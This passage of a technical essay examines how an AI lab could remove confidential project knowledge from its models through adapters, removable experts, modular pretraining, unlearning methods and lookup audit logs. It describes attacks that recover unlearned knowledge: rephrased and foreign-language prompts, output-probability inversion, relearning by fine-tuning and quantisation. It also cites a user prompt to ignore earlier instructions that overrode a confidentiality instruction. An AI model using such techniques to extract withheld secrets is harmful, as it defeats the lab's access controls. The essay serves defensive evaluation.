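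For each access level, Segal and colleagues then fine-tune the model that hadn't seen that level's documents, so that authorised users get an answer from two models that both know the material. With this addition, perplexity on the recipes was 16.9, close to the single model's 15.6. It was 25.2 on types of recipe that neither the system nor the user had special access to, compared with 19.9 for the single model.

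The DOMBA paper tested for leaks by planting a random seven-word phrase 30 times in the documents for each access level. In the single recipe model, only about one in 23,000 similar phrases was more likely than the planted one. With DOMBA, about one in seven was more likely for users without access. The base model had only 117 million parameters, so the quality figures may not apply to a modern system.

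DOMBA hides Harbour from people without access but doesn't remove it. To delete Harbour, the lab would have to retrain the model trained on it and every version fine-tuned from that model. It would also have to delete the version of the other model that it fine-tuned for Harbour's members. This is exact removal, but it could involve retraining about half of the system.

### Removable experts

Larger parts can hold more knowledge than adapters. FlexOlmo uses a mixture of experts, a design in which several blocks of weights, called experts, can process the same token. A small router scores each expert and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones.

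In FlexOlmo, each data owner starts with the same public model, freezes it and adds a copy of the model's expert blocks. The owner then trains only that copy and its router row on the private data. Training against the same frozen model keeps the separately trained experts compatible. To combine them, the developer puts the experts side by side and joins their router rows into one table. To remove a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and router row, with no further training.

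Shi and colleagues tested this with a public dataset and up to seven others, including news, code and academic papers. After they removed the news expert, the model did worse at writing news but about as well as before on other tasks. With four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across the benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for a model trained jointly on the same data using about twice as much computation. A joint model limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore to half the data, scored 46.3.

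Deleting an expert fully removes its dataset if the lab joined the router rows without further training. That version scored 46.7. The score rose to 47.8 when the developer took the optional step of tuning the whole router on public documents chosen to resemble each private dataset. Because those documents were chosen using the private data, after deleting an expert the lab should go back to the untuned router or tune it again without that dataset.

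Until the lab deletes an expert, the data used to train it remains at risk of extraction. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents from its training data and tried to get it to complete them. It reproduced 0.7 percent of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1 percent for a model that hadn't trained on the mathematics data. A model can also reveal a secret finding more easily than a whole document, because it can state the finding in different words.

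### Confining knowledge during training

Adapters and experts require the lab to train a general model first and add the private material later. A lab may instead want to include its own research in the main training run. Some newer methods allow this and direct what the model learns from chosen documents into weights that the lab can later switch off.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) divides the weights into a retained set and a removable set. When the model trains on a document that the lab may want to remove, the training program changes only the removable weights. On other documents, it sets the removable weights to zero so that the model learns to work without them. After training, the lab can set the removable weights to zero permanently. In the ideal case, where every label is correct and the training program keeps no shared running averages for the two sets, the retained weights would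 never depend on the forget set, so removal would be exact.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use a looser separation called GRAM. They add a small module for each restricted subject to a large shared core. A document on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module and sometimes also trains the core, with a probability of 50 percent in their tests on technical subjects. Training the core on some of these documents helps the model learn, but the core keeps some of their influence after the lab switches off the module, so GRAM only approximates retraining.

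Roland and colleagues found that GRAM closely matched separate models that had never trained on the restricted material. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction quality. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and the separate models scored 0.96. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separate models 0.65. Even a model that had never seen the topic could predict much of the text from its general knowledge of language.

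They also trained models with 800 million parameters on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to the separate models and used a fifth of the computation it took to train them all. A general model with LoRA adapters did about as well when it used one adapter at a time. It got worse with all the adapters on, whereas GRAM's performance on virology held steady with all its modules on. The pattern continued in models with up to 5 billion parameters, but the researchers haven't tested it at the scale of a leading lab's models.

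An AI lab's subjects may also be too similar to separate cleanly. Virology and Lisp have little in common, but Harbour probably shares methods, code and vocabulary with the lab's other projects. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when restricted knowledge overlaps heavily with knowledge the lab wants to keep. The lab would also have to set up the modules before training starts, so it would need to know by then which projects it might later withdraw.

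### When need-to-know cuts across the parts

A separate part works well when people gain or lose access to the whole of it. Suppose the lab has one adapter for Harbour. When Dana leaves, an administrator removes her from "harbour-members", and the system stops using that adapter for her questions. If the project closes, the lab deletes the adapter, and neither change requires training.

The lab may instead let Dana keep the 40 evaluation documents. It trained the Harbour adapter on all 400 documents and can't give her access to only what the adapter learned from those 40. The lab has to train one adapter on the 40 and another on the remaining 360, then replace the old adapter with these two. In the index, the same decision meant adding a group to the ACLs on 800 passages.

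| Change | What the lab does to the index | What the lab does to the adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Dana leaves Harbour | Removes her from the group | Removes her from the group |
| Dana keeps 40 documents | Adds a second group to their ACLs | Trains two adapters to replace one |
| The lab deletes one document | Deletes its passages | Retrains the adapter on the other 399 |
| Another team gains all of Harbour | Gives the team access to the documents | Gives the team access to the adapter |

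Harbour has 1 percent of the lab's tokens, so training on it takes at most about three GPU-hours by the earlier estimate, whether the lab puts the documents in one adapter or two. Repeated splits cause more trouble. If three overlapping groups within Harbour may each read different documents, the lab has to sort the 400 documents by which groups may read them, which can produce seven sets averaging 57 documents each. Each adapter then has less to learn from, and for a member of all three groups, the system would have to combine all seven adapters, which worked badly in Fleshman and Van Durme's tests.

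The lab could avoid this by starting with very small parts, but it would then have the same problem with every project. A better compromise may be to give each stable project its own part and leave documents with unusual or changing permissions in the index.

### Facts and outputs that outlast the removed part

Exact unlearning removes only the influence of the documents the lab lists. A model retrained without any of the 400 project documents may still learn from the monthly staff report that Harbour's method did not scale. The removal would be exact by Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, even though the model still contained the secret.

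An incomplete list can matter a lot. In one test, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data. Each separate model trained on all the unlabelled documents and skipped only the labelled ones on subjects it wasn't meant to learn. These models still learned a lot about the restricted subjects, scoring 0.85 on average. GRAM trained on the unlabelled documents with its core and all its modules switched on. It scored 0.60, possibly because the modules had already specialised and absorbed much of their content. So a lab that can't find every Harbour document may get a better result from an approximate method than from retraining on an incomplete list.

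DOMBA has a similar weakness. It works only if no secret appears in both halves of the training data, because a secret that both models were trained on can appear in the combined answer. Segal and colleagues expect that most organisations can divide their documents this way. An AI lab may find it harder, since researchers move between projects and reuse one another's findings.

Secrets can also spread through the model's outputs. Suppose the lab switches on the Harbour adapter, generates 100,000 answers and uses them to train next year's model. Deleting the adapter has no effect on that model. Segal and colleagues propose training a single student model to imitate DOMBA, so that the lab can run one model instead of two. This carries the same risk, because the student learns from the combined answers and the lab can't remove Harbour from it by retraining one of the original pair. To keep removal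 possible, the lab has to record which parts were active when it generated each training example.

### Comparing the old and new models

Exact removal protects the new model, but someone who also has the old model can compare the two. If the lab removed the forget set and changed nothing else, the differences between the models point to what that set contained.

*AdapterSwap* reports that Mistral's perplexity on removed pages was 1.4 with the old adapter and 15.4 with the new one, which shows how clearly the two versions can differ on removed text. Someone with both versions could test a list of possible Harbour findings and look for those the old one predicted much more confidently. Without the new version, it would be harder to tell whether the old one was confident because it had trained on a statement or because the statement was easy to guess.

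Segal and colleagues used this kind of comparison in one of their leak tests, looking at the probabilities that a trained model and a reference model gave to real secrets and to decoys of the same type. For ordinary models trained on all the data, a real secret ranked above a decoy 81 percent of the time with recipes and 83 percent with film reviews. They didn't test a pair of models from before and after a removal, but such a pair could work even better, because the two models should differ less in other ways.

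The lab therefore has to destroy every checkpoint that contains Harbour or store it where ordinary staff can't run it. In a SISA system with 50 slices, if Harbour is in slice 30, the lab can keep the checkpoints it saved before training on that slice. Later checkpoints and the finished model all contain Harbour. The lab also has to destroy or restrict any backups that contain Harbour, and any such copies that researchers made for their own experiments.

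Adapters need particular care because they are easy to copy. Fleshman and Van Durme's adapters had less than 0.1 percent as many weights as the base model. At that proportion, an adapter for a model with 70 billion parameters would be at most 140 megabytes, small enough to fit easily on a phone. It would also contain most of what the model had learned about Harbour, so the lab should restrict the file at least as tightly as the project's own documents. A former employee who kept a copy and can still get the base model can attach the adapter and question the model as before.

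## Adjusting weights to remove knowledge

When Harbour's results are in a model's main weights, retraining the model without them can take weeks. Approximate unlearning is quicker because the lab adjusts the weights it already has, but a retrained model is still the standard for judging the result.

### Choosing, changing and testing

The lab first chooses two sets of text. The forget set could be Harbour's 400 documents, or questions and answers that staff write from them. The retain set is a sample of the material that training should leave intact, such as other projects' documents and ordinary text. A short training run then changes the weights. Afterwards the lab tests the model on both sets, because poor results on the forget set could also come from general damage to the model.

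Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe the ideal as a distance. If *p\** is the distribution of answers from a model retrained without the forget set, and *p*ᵤ is the distribution from the adjusted model, unlearning should make *p*ᵤ as close as possible to *p\**. The lab doesn't have *p\**, since retraining is what it wants to avoid, so most methods minimise a substitute:

*L* = *L*(forget) + λ*L*(retain)

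The first term makes the forget set harder to recall, the second protects the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The retain term can be the ordinary prediction error on the retain set, or it can measure how far the model's predictions on that set have moved from the original model's.

By the estimate used earlier for retraining, one pass over Harbour's 2 million tokens and an equal amount of retain text would take a little over one GPU-hour on a model with 70 billion parameters. Repeating all of the lab's document training would take about 290 GPU-hours. Unlearning would therefore take much less compute than retraining, even if the lab tries dozens of settings.

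### Three objectives

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It minimises

*L*(GA) = E[log π(*x*)]

where π(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a text *x*, and E is the average over the forget set. Each step makes Harbour's sentences less likely. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the objective keeps rewarding further reductions after the model has stopped producing the text. The changes spread to weights that other knowledge depends on, and the model can end up writing nonsense.

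Negative preference optimisation (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. It treats the forget set as a collection of rejected answers and minimises

*L*(NPO) = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)))]

The method multiplies each text's gradient ascent update by 2σ(β log(π/π₀)), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give the text, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how soon the updates shrink. At the start, π equals π₀ and the multiplier is 1. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.54 once the text's log probability has dropped by 10, and to 0.013 once it has dropped by 50.

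Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its answers. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write the objective as

*L*(RMU) = E[Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖²]

where *h*(*t*) is the list of activations in a chosen layer when the model reads token *t*, **u** is a fixed random direction, *c* sets its length, and the sum runs over the tokens of a text. Training pushes the activations for all Harbour text towards the same meaningless pattern, so later layers have little to work with. A retain term keeps the activations for other text near their original values.

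### Silence, resistance and absence

People use "unlearned" for three different results. The first is silence, where the model doesn't state a finding when staff ask ordinary questions. The second is resistance, where people who try to extract the finding can't easily get it. The third and strongest is absence, where the weights no longer contain the information. A determined user can sometimes extract a fact from a silent model, and a model that resists every known attack can still have the fact in its weights.

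*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines what it means for a fact to be absent from a model's weights, using the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948 as an example. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should be the same, apart from chance, as the same process would have produced had the true year been 1949. The paper writes this as *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the correct answer, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* measures how much one reveals about the other. If Harbour found that a training method fails after 40,000 steps, absence would mean that nobody could tell from the weights whether the number was 40,000 or 60,000.

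Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. They class gradient ascent and NPO as aiming for removal and RMU as aiming for suppression, but they note growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge often just suppress it. The lab therefore has to choose its tests based on whether it needs the knowledge removed or only suppressed.

| Test | Result it measures | What it can miss |
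|---|---|---|
| Direct and rephrased questions | Silence | Knowledge that appears only under unusual prompts |
| Hostile prompts and output probabilities | Resistance | Attacks nobody has tried |
| Probes of activations | Resistance to people who can inspect the model | Knowledge that the test prompts don't activate |
| Further training on related material | Absence | Facts hidden separately from one another |

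A test of whether knowledge has been removed from a model is more informative when the model fails it. If anyone recovers a finding that they couldn't have guessed, the model still had it, but if nobody does, someone using a better test still might.

### Questions, probabilities and probes

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families. They used multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. One model answered 66.5 percent correctly before unlearning and around 30 percent after unlearning with RMU or a method called ELM. Guessing would score 25 percent.

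They then rephrased the questions, translated them or put irrelevant text in front of them. With filler text in Hindi, the ELM model's score rose to 57.3 percent, so most of the knowledge was still there. RMU and two other methods resisted these changes without much loss of general ability. Four more also resisted them, but those models had become worse at general questions, so part of their resistance may have come from damage to the model as a whole.

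Output probabilities can reveal an answer that the model never writes. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented details of 400 people, including postcodes and insurance numbers, then applied five unlearning methods to some of them. After one version of gradient ascent, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But among letters and digits, the correct character often had the lowest probability. The researchers used this pattern to recover up to 97 percent of the postcodes.

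Unlearning had pushed the postcode's characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, which revealed them, because a model that had never seen the postcode would be unlikely to rank them last. A research finding has no fixed format, but unlearning can reveal it in a similar way. If a model without Harbour's documents would give the method a 60 percent chance of failing, and the unlearned model gives it 1 percent, the difference suggests that the method did fail. The lab should therefore aim to match the probabilities of a model that never had the documents, and treat a much lower probability as a leak.

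In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, on a model's activations to decide whether a text belonged to the forget set. The probes still worked after every major type of unlearning the researchers tried, both on invented authors and on real news and books.

The probes detected only that a text came from the forget set and didn't recover its contents. Some of the signal could come from the unlearning itself, if the method makes the model react oddly to those texts. Goel and colleagues address this by measuring how much information about membership in the forget set the original and adjusted models share. Known reconstruction attacks worked better when the models shared more of it. Membership can matter for a lab too, because someone with a list of plausible findings could check which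 ones the model treats as Harbour's.

Finding nothing with a probe doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, either. Jang and colleagues found nothing useful when they probed RMU models, but Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which handwritten conversations bypassed RMU.

### Recovery through further training

In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test to detect knowledge that remains in a model after unlearning, without teaching it again. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of unrelated events, where knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. Then they trained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Any improvement on the 157 had to come from knowledge already in the weights.

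After unlearning facts from its original training, Llama 3 8B was trained again on some of them and regained at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same extra training. This held for RMU, for gradient ascent with a retain term, and for training on wrong answers. Unlearning had probably trained the model not to output this kind of fact in general, and retraining on some of the facts reversed that for all of them.

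The researchers checked the test on a model that they knew still contained the unlearned information. They trained invented birthdays into the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35 percent, but further training quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

The results were different for birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added by ordinary fine-tuning. RMU still failed, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2 percent at best, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, recovery after those two methods was little better than guessing. This matters because a lab would often add its secrets by fine-tuning. However, Deeb and Roger had only one such dataset and warned that fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look better than it is.

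*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) later confirmed that RMU is weak against this kind of test. A modest amount of further training raised an RMU model's accuracy on the removed subjects by 27 percentage points. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general behavior, so resistance to relearning is meaningful only if the model still works.

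Further training can bring back forgotten knowledge even when the training text isn't about the secret. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the sentences mattered more than their topic, whereas earlier researchers had thought that text on the same topic was most likely to bring knowledge back. The team made a model forget ten fictional authors, then trained one copy on other facts about those authors and another on questions about the names of different authors. The second set was unrelated to the forgotten authors but used the same sentence pattern as the test questions.

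Training on the matching pattern consistently restored more names. In one comparison using gradient ascent, training on the same authors restored none, while a few updates on similarly worded questions about other people restored some. Yoon and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier evidence that topic mattered. The on-topic datasets were larger, so the models had trained on them for longer. With equal training, even meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as text about the books did.

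At an AI lab, this could happen by accident. If the lab removes Harbour from a model in June and trains the same model on another project's logs in July, some of Harbour's results might come back, because experiment logs tend to follow a template. Nobody has tested this with real research logs, but the lab could check for it by repeating its Harbour questions after every later training run.

### Recovery through rounding

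Labs often quantise a model before putting it into service, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. In simple quantisation, a weight *w* becomes

*Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w*/Δ), with Δ = max|*w*|/2^(*N*−1)

where *N* is the number of bits and the maximum is taken over a block of weights. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.230 to 0.236. With eight bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values round to different numbers. With four bits, Δ is 0.1 and both round to 0.2, so quantisation erases the change.

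Unlearning methods make small changes to the weights to protect the rest of the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that with methods that included a retain term, models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83 percent after four-bit quantisation.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a rise from about 13 to 54 percent on news articles. Their detailed scores suggest that this rise reflects word-for-word recall. Averaged over the four methods with a retain term, quantisation raised the score for repeating the articles' text from 7.8 to 31.5. It raised the score for answering questions about the articles, which was already 34.7, to 51.5. A lab cares more about the second measure,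 because a finding is just as sensitive when reworded.

They argue that forgetting fails because it holds only in a narrow region around the new weights, and rounding moves the model out of it. Their remedy changes only the layers that matter most for forgetting. It also adds rounding errors to the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that training finds a broader region where forgetting holds. With this method, the quantised models' question score fell from 51.5 to 31.2, but their score on knowledge they were meant to keep also fell, from 47.6 to 35.1.

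Quantisation does not restore all unlearned information. When Hu and colleagues quantised models that had unlearned postcodes and similar details, little of that information came back. They argue that such facts are isolated, whereas ordinary knowledge is entangled with much else. Harbour contains both kinds. A particular learning rate is like a postcode, while the reason a method fails is connected to much of what the model knows about training. In either case, the lab should test both the full-precision model and the quantised model that staff will use.

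### Damage to other knowledge

Entanglement also means that removing knowledge of one thing can damage knowledge of another. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, studied this with people, places and other named things. They looked for pairs that produce very similar activations inside a model, even if the two have no obvious connection. Then they removed the model's knowledge of one of each pair and measured the effect on the other, scoring the model's answers from 0 to 1.

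Knowledge of related items that nobody had asked to remove fell by 0.331 on average, compared with 0.082 for unrelated items. When the researchers removed the same number of items at random, the drop was only 0.052. So the damage depended on the overlap, not on the size of the request. Someone could exploit this by requesting a harmless-looking deletion to damage knowledge of a chosen subject.

The usual checks would miss this damage because they cover only the requested items and general ability. The proposed repair method identifies the overlapping items in advance and retrains the model on them after unlearning, while trying to keep the requested items suppressed. In one test on general facts, it raised the score on the damaged items from 0.498 to 0.800, close to the original 0.842, but the score on the items meant to stay suppressed also rose, from 0.377 to 0.590.

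Harbour wasn't chosen to overlap with anything, so the average damage might be closer to the random case. But the lab's projects share methods and vocabulary, so removing Harbour could make the model less accurate about another project, and a general benchmark would barely show it. The lab should write test questions for every project it wants to keep in the model.

### Defences against relearning

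Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for the ease of relearning, along with a defence based on it. A model's activations vary a lot in a few directions, the dominant components, and only a little in many others, the minor components. The researchers found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant ones. These are common to many texts, so almost any related training moves them back, often by more than 90 percent. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that relearning reverses is about

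1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

where σ² is the variance in that direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. If *c*σ²*T* is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95 percent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 3 percent.

The defence removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the changes are concentrated in the minor components. The researchers tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with a test like Deeb and Roger's. The table shows accuracy on questions about computer security, on which the original model scored 57.6 percent.

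| Method | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain blocks in the model away from their original values, and CIR removes common directions from the weight updates. The defence barely helped RMU. Added to the other two methods, it brought the score after further training close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the general knowledge score fell only slightly, from 65.1 to 64.7 percent. Results were similar on biology and on the years of events.

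This is the best evidence so far that approximate unlearning can survive retraining on related facts. The researchers leave hostile prompts and quantisation to future work, and they caution against treating the method as a complete guarantee. All three tests also used separate factual questions.

Changing the forget set may also help. Yoon and colleagues rewrote each forget question in many sentence forms before unlearning, so that the forgetting wouldn't depend on one pattern. This reduced relearning, sped up unlearning and did less harm to other knowledge. A lab could easily add this step by having a model paraphrase Harbour's findings, but it would then have to track and delete the paraphrases, which would be new copies of the secrets.

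In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) take the more radical approach of discarding the old weights. Their argument begins with an experiment in which they trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly identical. When they trained the bilingual model on Korean again, it still learned the language much faster than the English-only model. A newly initialised model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

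A model can therefore pass every comparison of outputs and still hold the knowledge. This also means that a lab can make a model unlearn a subject as well as possible, then train a fresh model to imitate it. The fresh model learns the old model's behavior without the knowledge left in its weights. In tests on Korean and multiplication, this made relearning considerably slower, in some cases nearly as slow as in a model that had never seen the material. The method worked less well when unlearning had produced a poor teacher model.

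Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly. The student starts from

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, β scales the noise and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Higher values of α gave more protection and needed more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent of the computation. On the more realistic weapons questions, using a model with 2 billion parameters, the method slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by an average of 4.88 percent. The researchers think they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training had.

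Whether this saves the invented lab compute depends on when it trained the model on Harbour. If the lab added Harbour in the final document stage and kept an earlier checkpoint, repeating that stage without Harbour would take much less compute than training a fresh student, which would have to relearn everything else the model knows. Distillation makes sense if Harbour went in early, or if the lab was going to distil the model into a smaller one anyway, in which case unlearning first adds little compute.

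### Retrieved instructions

The lab can also leave the weights unchanged and instruct the model not to reveal the material. In Ren and colleagues' version, a retrieval store holds the material to be withheld. When a question matches something in the store, the system adds a confidentiality instruction to the prompt, and the model declines to answer. They class this as suppression, which fits the three goals, since the method is meant to produce silence, may provide some resistance, and can't produce absence.

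An experiment in *DUET* (2026) shows that a user's prompt can override an instruction to withhold knowledge. A prefix telling a model not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter lowered its score on 500 questions from 39.99 to 4.52, but the score rose back to 37.62 when the user's prompt told the model to ignore earlier instructions. When a model was instead trained to imitate the cautious behavior without the prefix, the same attack raised its score only from 5.98 to 7.27. The trained model had no instruction to override, but this test doesn't show whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

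As with steering, the lab can vary retrieved instructions by user and change them quickly. It could use them as a stopgap while it prepares a new model. But anyone who can run the weights without the retrieval system gets the original model. The store also has to contain Harbour's findings, or a close description of them, so it needs the same protection as the project's own documents.

### Applying this to research findings

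In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the lab's situation. They trained models on invented personal details of 5,000 people, applied twenty published unlearning methods and then ran each model as an agent. They looked for these secrets in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, search results, summaries and final answers. With one model and no unlearning, secrets from the weights appeared most often in summaries, in 73 percent of cases.

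None of the twenty methods demonstrably removed the secrets. Most left them easy to elicit, broke the agent, or failed to match a retrained model. One method, which trained the model to refuse, resisted the researchers' attempts to elicit the secrets, but they couldn't verify that the knowledge was gone. The only approach that achieved selective forgetting garbles names in the question before the model reads it, which leaves the weights unchanged. The best-ranked method also varied between models, so a lab can't simply adopt whichever did best on another model.

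These findings are less encouraging than Deeb and Roger's for fine-tuned birthdays, but the two studies used different methods and standards, and Yu and colleagues also required the agent to remain usable. Until someone reconciles the results, a lab has no good reason to assume that fine-tuned secrets are easier to remove. Yu and colleagues also placed secrets in prompts and search indexes, where common unlearning tests reported no leak because they examine only the weights. A lab that audits the weights therefore still needs to check the index after a deletion.

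None of these tests cover the added problem of research findings, which can be scattered across many documents. A birthday appears in one kind of sentence, so a test question can target it directly. Harbour's main result might be spread across 60 experiment logs, a dozen arguments in design notes and a change in how the team planned its later runs, with no single document stating all of it. If the retain set includes a monthly staff report or another project's notes that repeat part of the result, the retain term will train the model to keep what the forget term is meant to remove.

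The strongest test of whether knowledge is gone also becomes hard to use. Deeb and Roger's method needs facts that reveal nothing about one another, and they acknowledge that it can't test for the removal of a skill such as coding. Insights present a similar problem. If the lab trained the model on half of Harbour's conclusions, the model could work out the other half by reasoning, and the lab couldn't tell whether it had done that or recovered them from its weights. The lab could compare the results with those from the same training on a model that never had Harbour, but this would require a suitable earlier checkpoint. A lab that has such a checkpoint may be better off retraining from it.

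A lab could prepare for this by adding a few hundred invented facts to a project's documents before training, such as settings for experiments that never took place. After unlearning, it could run the relearning test on those facts. Failing the test would show that the method hadn't worked, but passing would be weaker evidence that it had, because invented facts, like birthdays, are isolated and may be easier to remove than the project's ideas. To test the ideas, the lab could ask the model to plan new experiments and count how often it avoids the dead ends that Harbour discovered, compared with a model never trained on the documents.

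The last difference is who might try to recover the knowledge. Staff who can fine-tune the lab's models have the kind of access that defeated RMU and most other methods. A researcher could try this without Harbour's documents, since fine-tuning on facts of the same kind or sentences of the same form may be enough. To rely on unlearning, the lab would have to keep staff from training or copying the unlearned weights, and lock away every earlier version.

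What the lab needs from unlearning depends on why it is withdrawing access. Unlearning doesn't help when Dana changes team, because it would take Harbour away from the other 29 members too. If the project closes and staff can only send prompts to the model, silence and reasonable resistance may be enough, and current methods can sometimes provide them. If the model itself has lost clearance, the lab needs absence, because a silent model can still use the information in its weights. No approximate method has yet been shown to achieve absence for research findings, so the lab should retrain the model or stop using it.

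## Recording each lookup

Changing permissions, deleting documents and retraining a model limit what people can learn in future, but the lab needs an audit trail to find out what they have already learned. A retrieval system can supply much of that trail, because it has to run a search before giving the model a document, and it can record each search.

### What a record contains

Suppose Dana, while still on Harbour, asks her research agent why the project's long training runs fail. A useful record of that lookup has eight parts.

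| Part | Dana's lookup | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Dana | Whom to ask about the lookup |
| Agent | Research agent, version 4.2 | Whether a faulty agent caused it |
| Task | Draft the June project review | Whether the task required these documents |
| Query | "Why do long runs fail?" | What the person or agent was looking for |
| Documents | H-112, version 3, passages 7 and 8 | Exactly which text left the index |
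| Permission rule | Member of "harbour-members" | Why the system allowed it |
| Time | 8 June 2026, 09:05:14 UTC | Whether it came before or after a permission change |
| Answer | The model's full reply | What the model told her |

SP 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, covers much of this list. Under AU-3, an audit record must show the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. An optional addition, AU-3(1), allows for other details the organisation chooses, such as the access rule the system applied. Another, AU-12(4), covers search terms used on data sets containing personal information. The catalogue doesn't specifically list the task, the document version or the model's answer, so a lab would have to add those itself.

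Recording the query matters most when the system returns nothing. An index that filters by permission before it searches never checks whether forbidden passages match the query. When Dana searches such an index for Harbour after leaving the project, the system has no refusal to record, so her query is the only trace of the attempt.

NIST notes that an organisation able to log every file access may choose to do so only in certain circumstances because of the load on the system. Recording lookups should add little load. If the invented lab's 600 staff each ask 20 questions a day and each record takes 2 kilobytes, a year of records takes up about 9 gigabytes.

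Microsoft publishes the format of its audit log for Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Each entry can include the user, the time, and the names and versions of the agent and the model. For every file Copilot used, the entry can give an identifier, a name, a sensitivity label and the type of access, such as reading or modifying. The common properties Microsoft lists don't include the file's version, the passages Copilot used or the user's task. They include policy details for blocked or restricted access, but apparently not the rule that allowed an ordinary read. An investigator could use such an entry to establish that Copilot read a file for Dana, but perhaps not whether the file already contained the leaked result.

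OpenAI's in-house data agent summarises its steps beside each answer and links to the results of its database queries, which helps employees check its work. In describing the agent, Xu and colleagues don't mention a separate log for investigators.

### The agent and the person behind it

All 600 staff use the same research agent, so if the log names only the agent, investigators can't tell one person's lookups from another's. If it names only Dana, they can't tell whether she typed a question herself or left an agent running that fetched 300 documents overnight. They also can't find who else used the same version of the agent if it turns out to be faulty.

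AU-10, the control on non-repudiation, requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting on that person's behalf, took a particular action. This evidence is harder to provide when one agent starts another. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, each agent and each outside service keep their own records and attach a shared identifier for the original request. The information they pass along also identifies the acting program and whoever it is acting for.

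In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three made the mistake.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the records to show how permissions change during a task. Suppose Dana asks her agent for a project review at 11:50, and the agent starts a second agent to search the index. An administrator removes Dana from Harbour at 12:00. If the second agent receives a Harbour passage at 12:05, the record should link that lookup to Dana and include the permission the system relied on. Investigators can then see that the system was still using an outdated permission.

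A scheduled task may run with no person present, so the record should name whoever set up or last approved the schedule. The lab should reassign or stop the task when that person changes teams.

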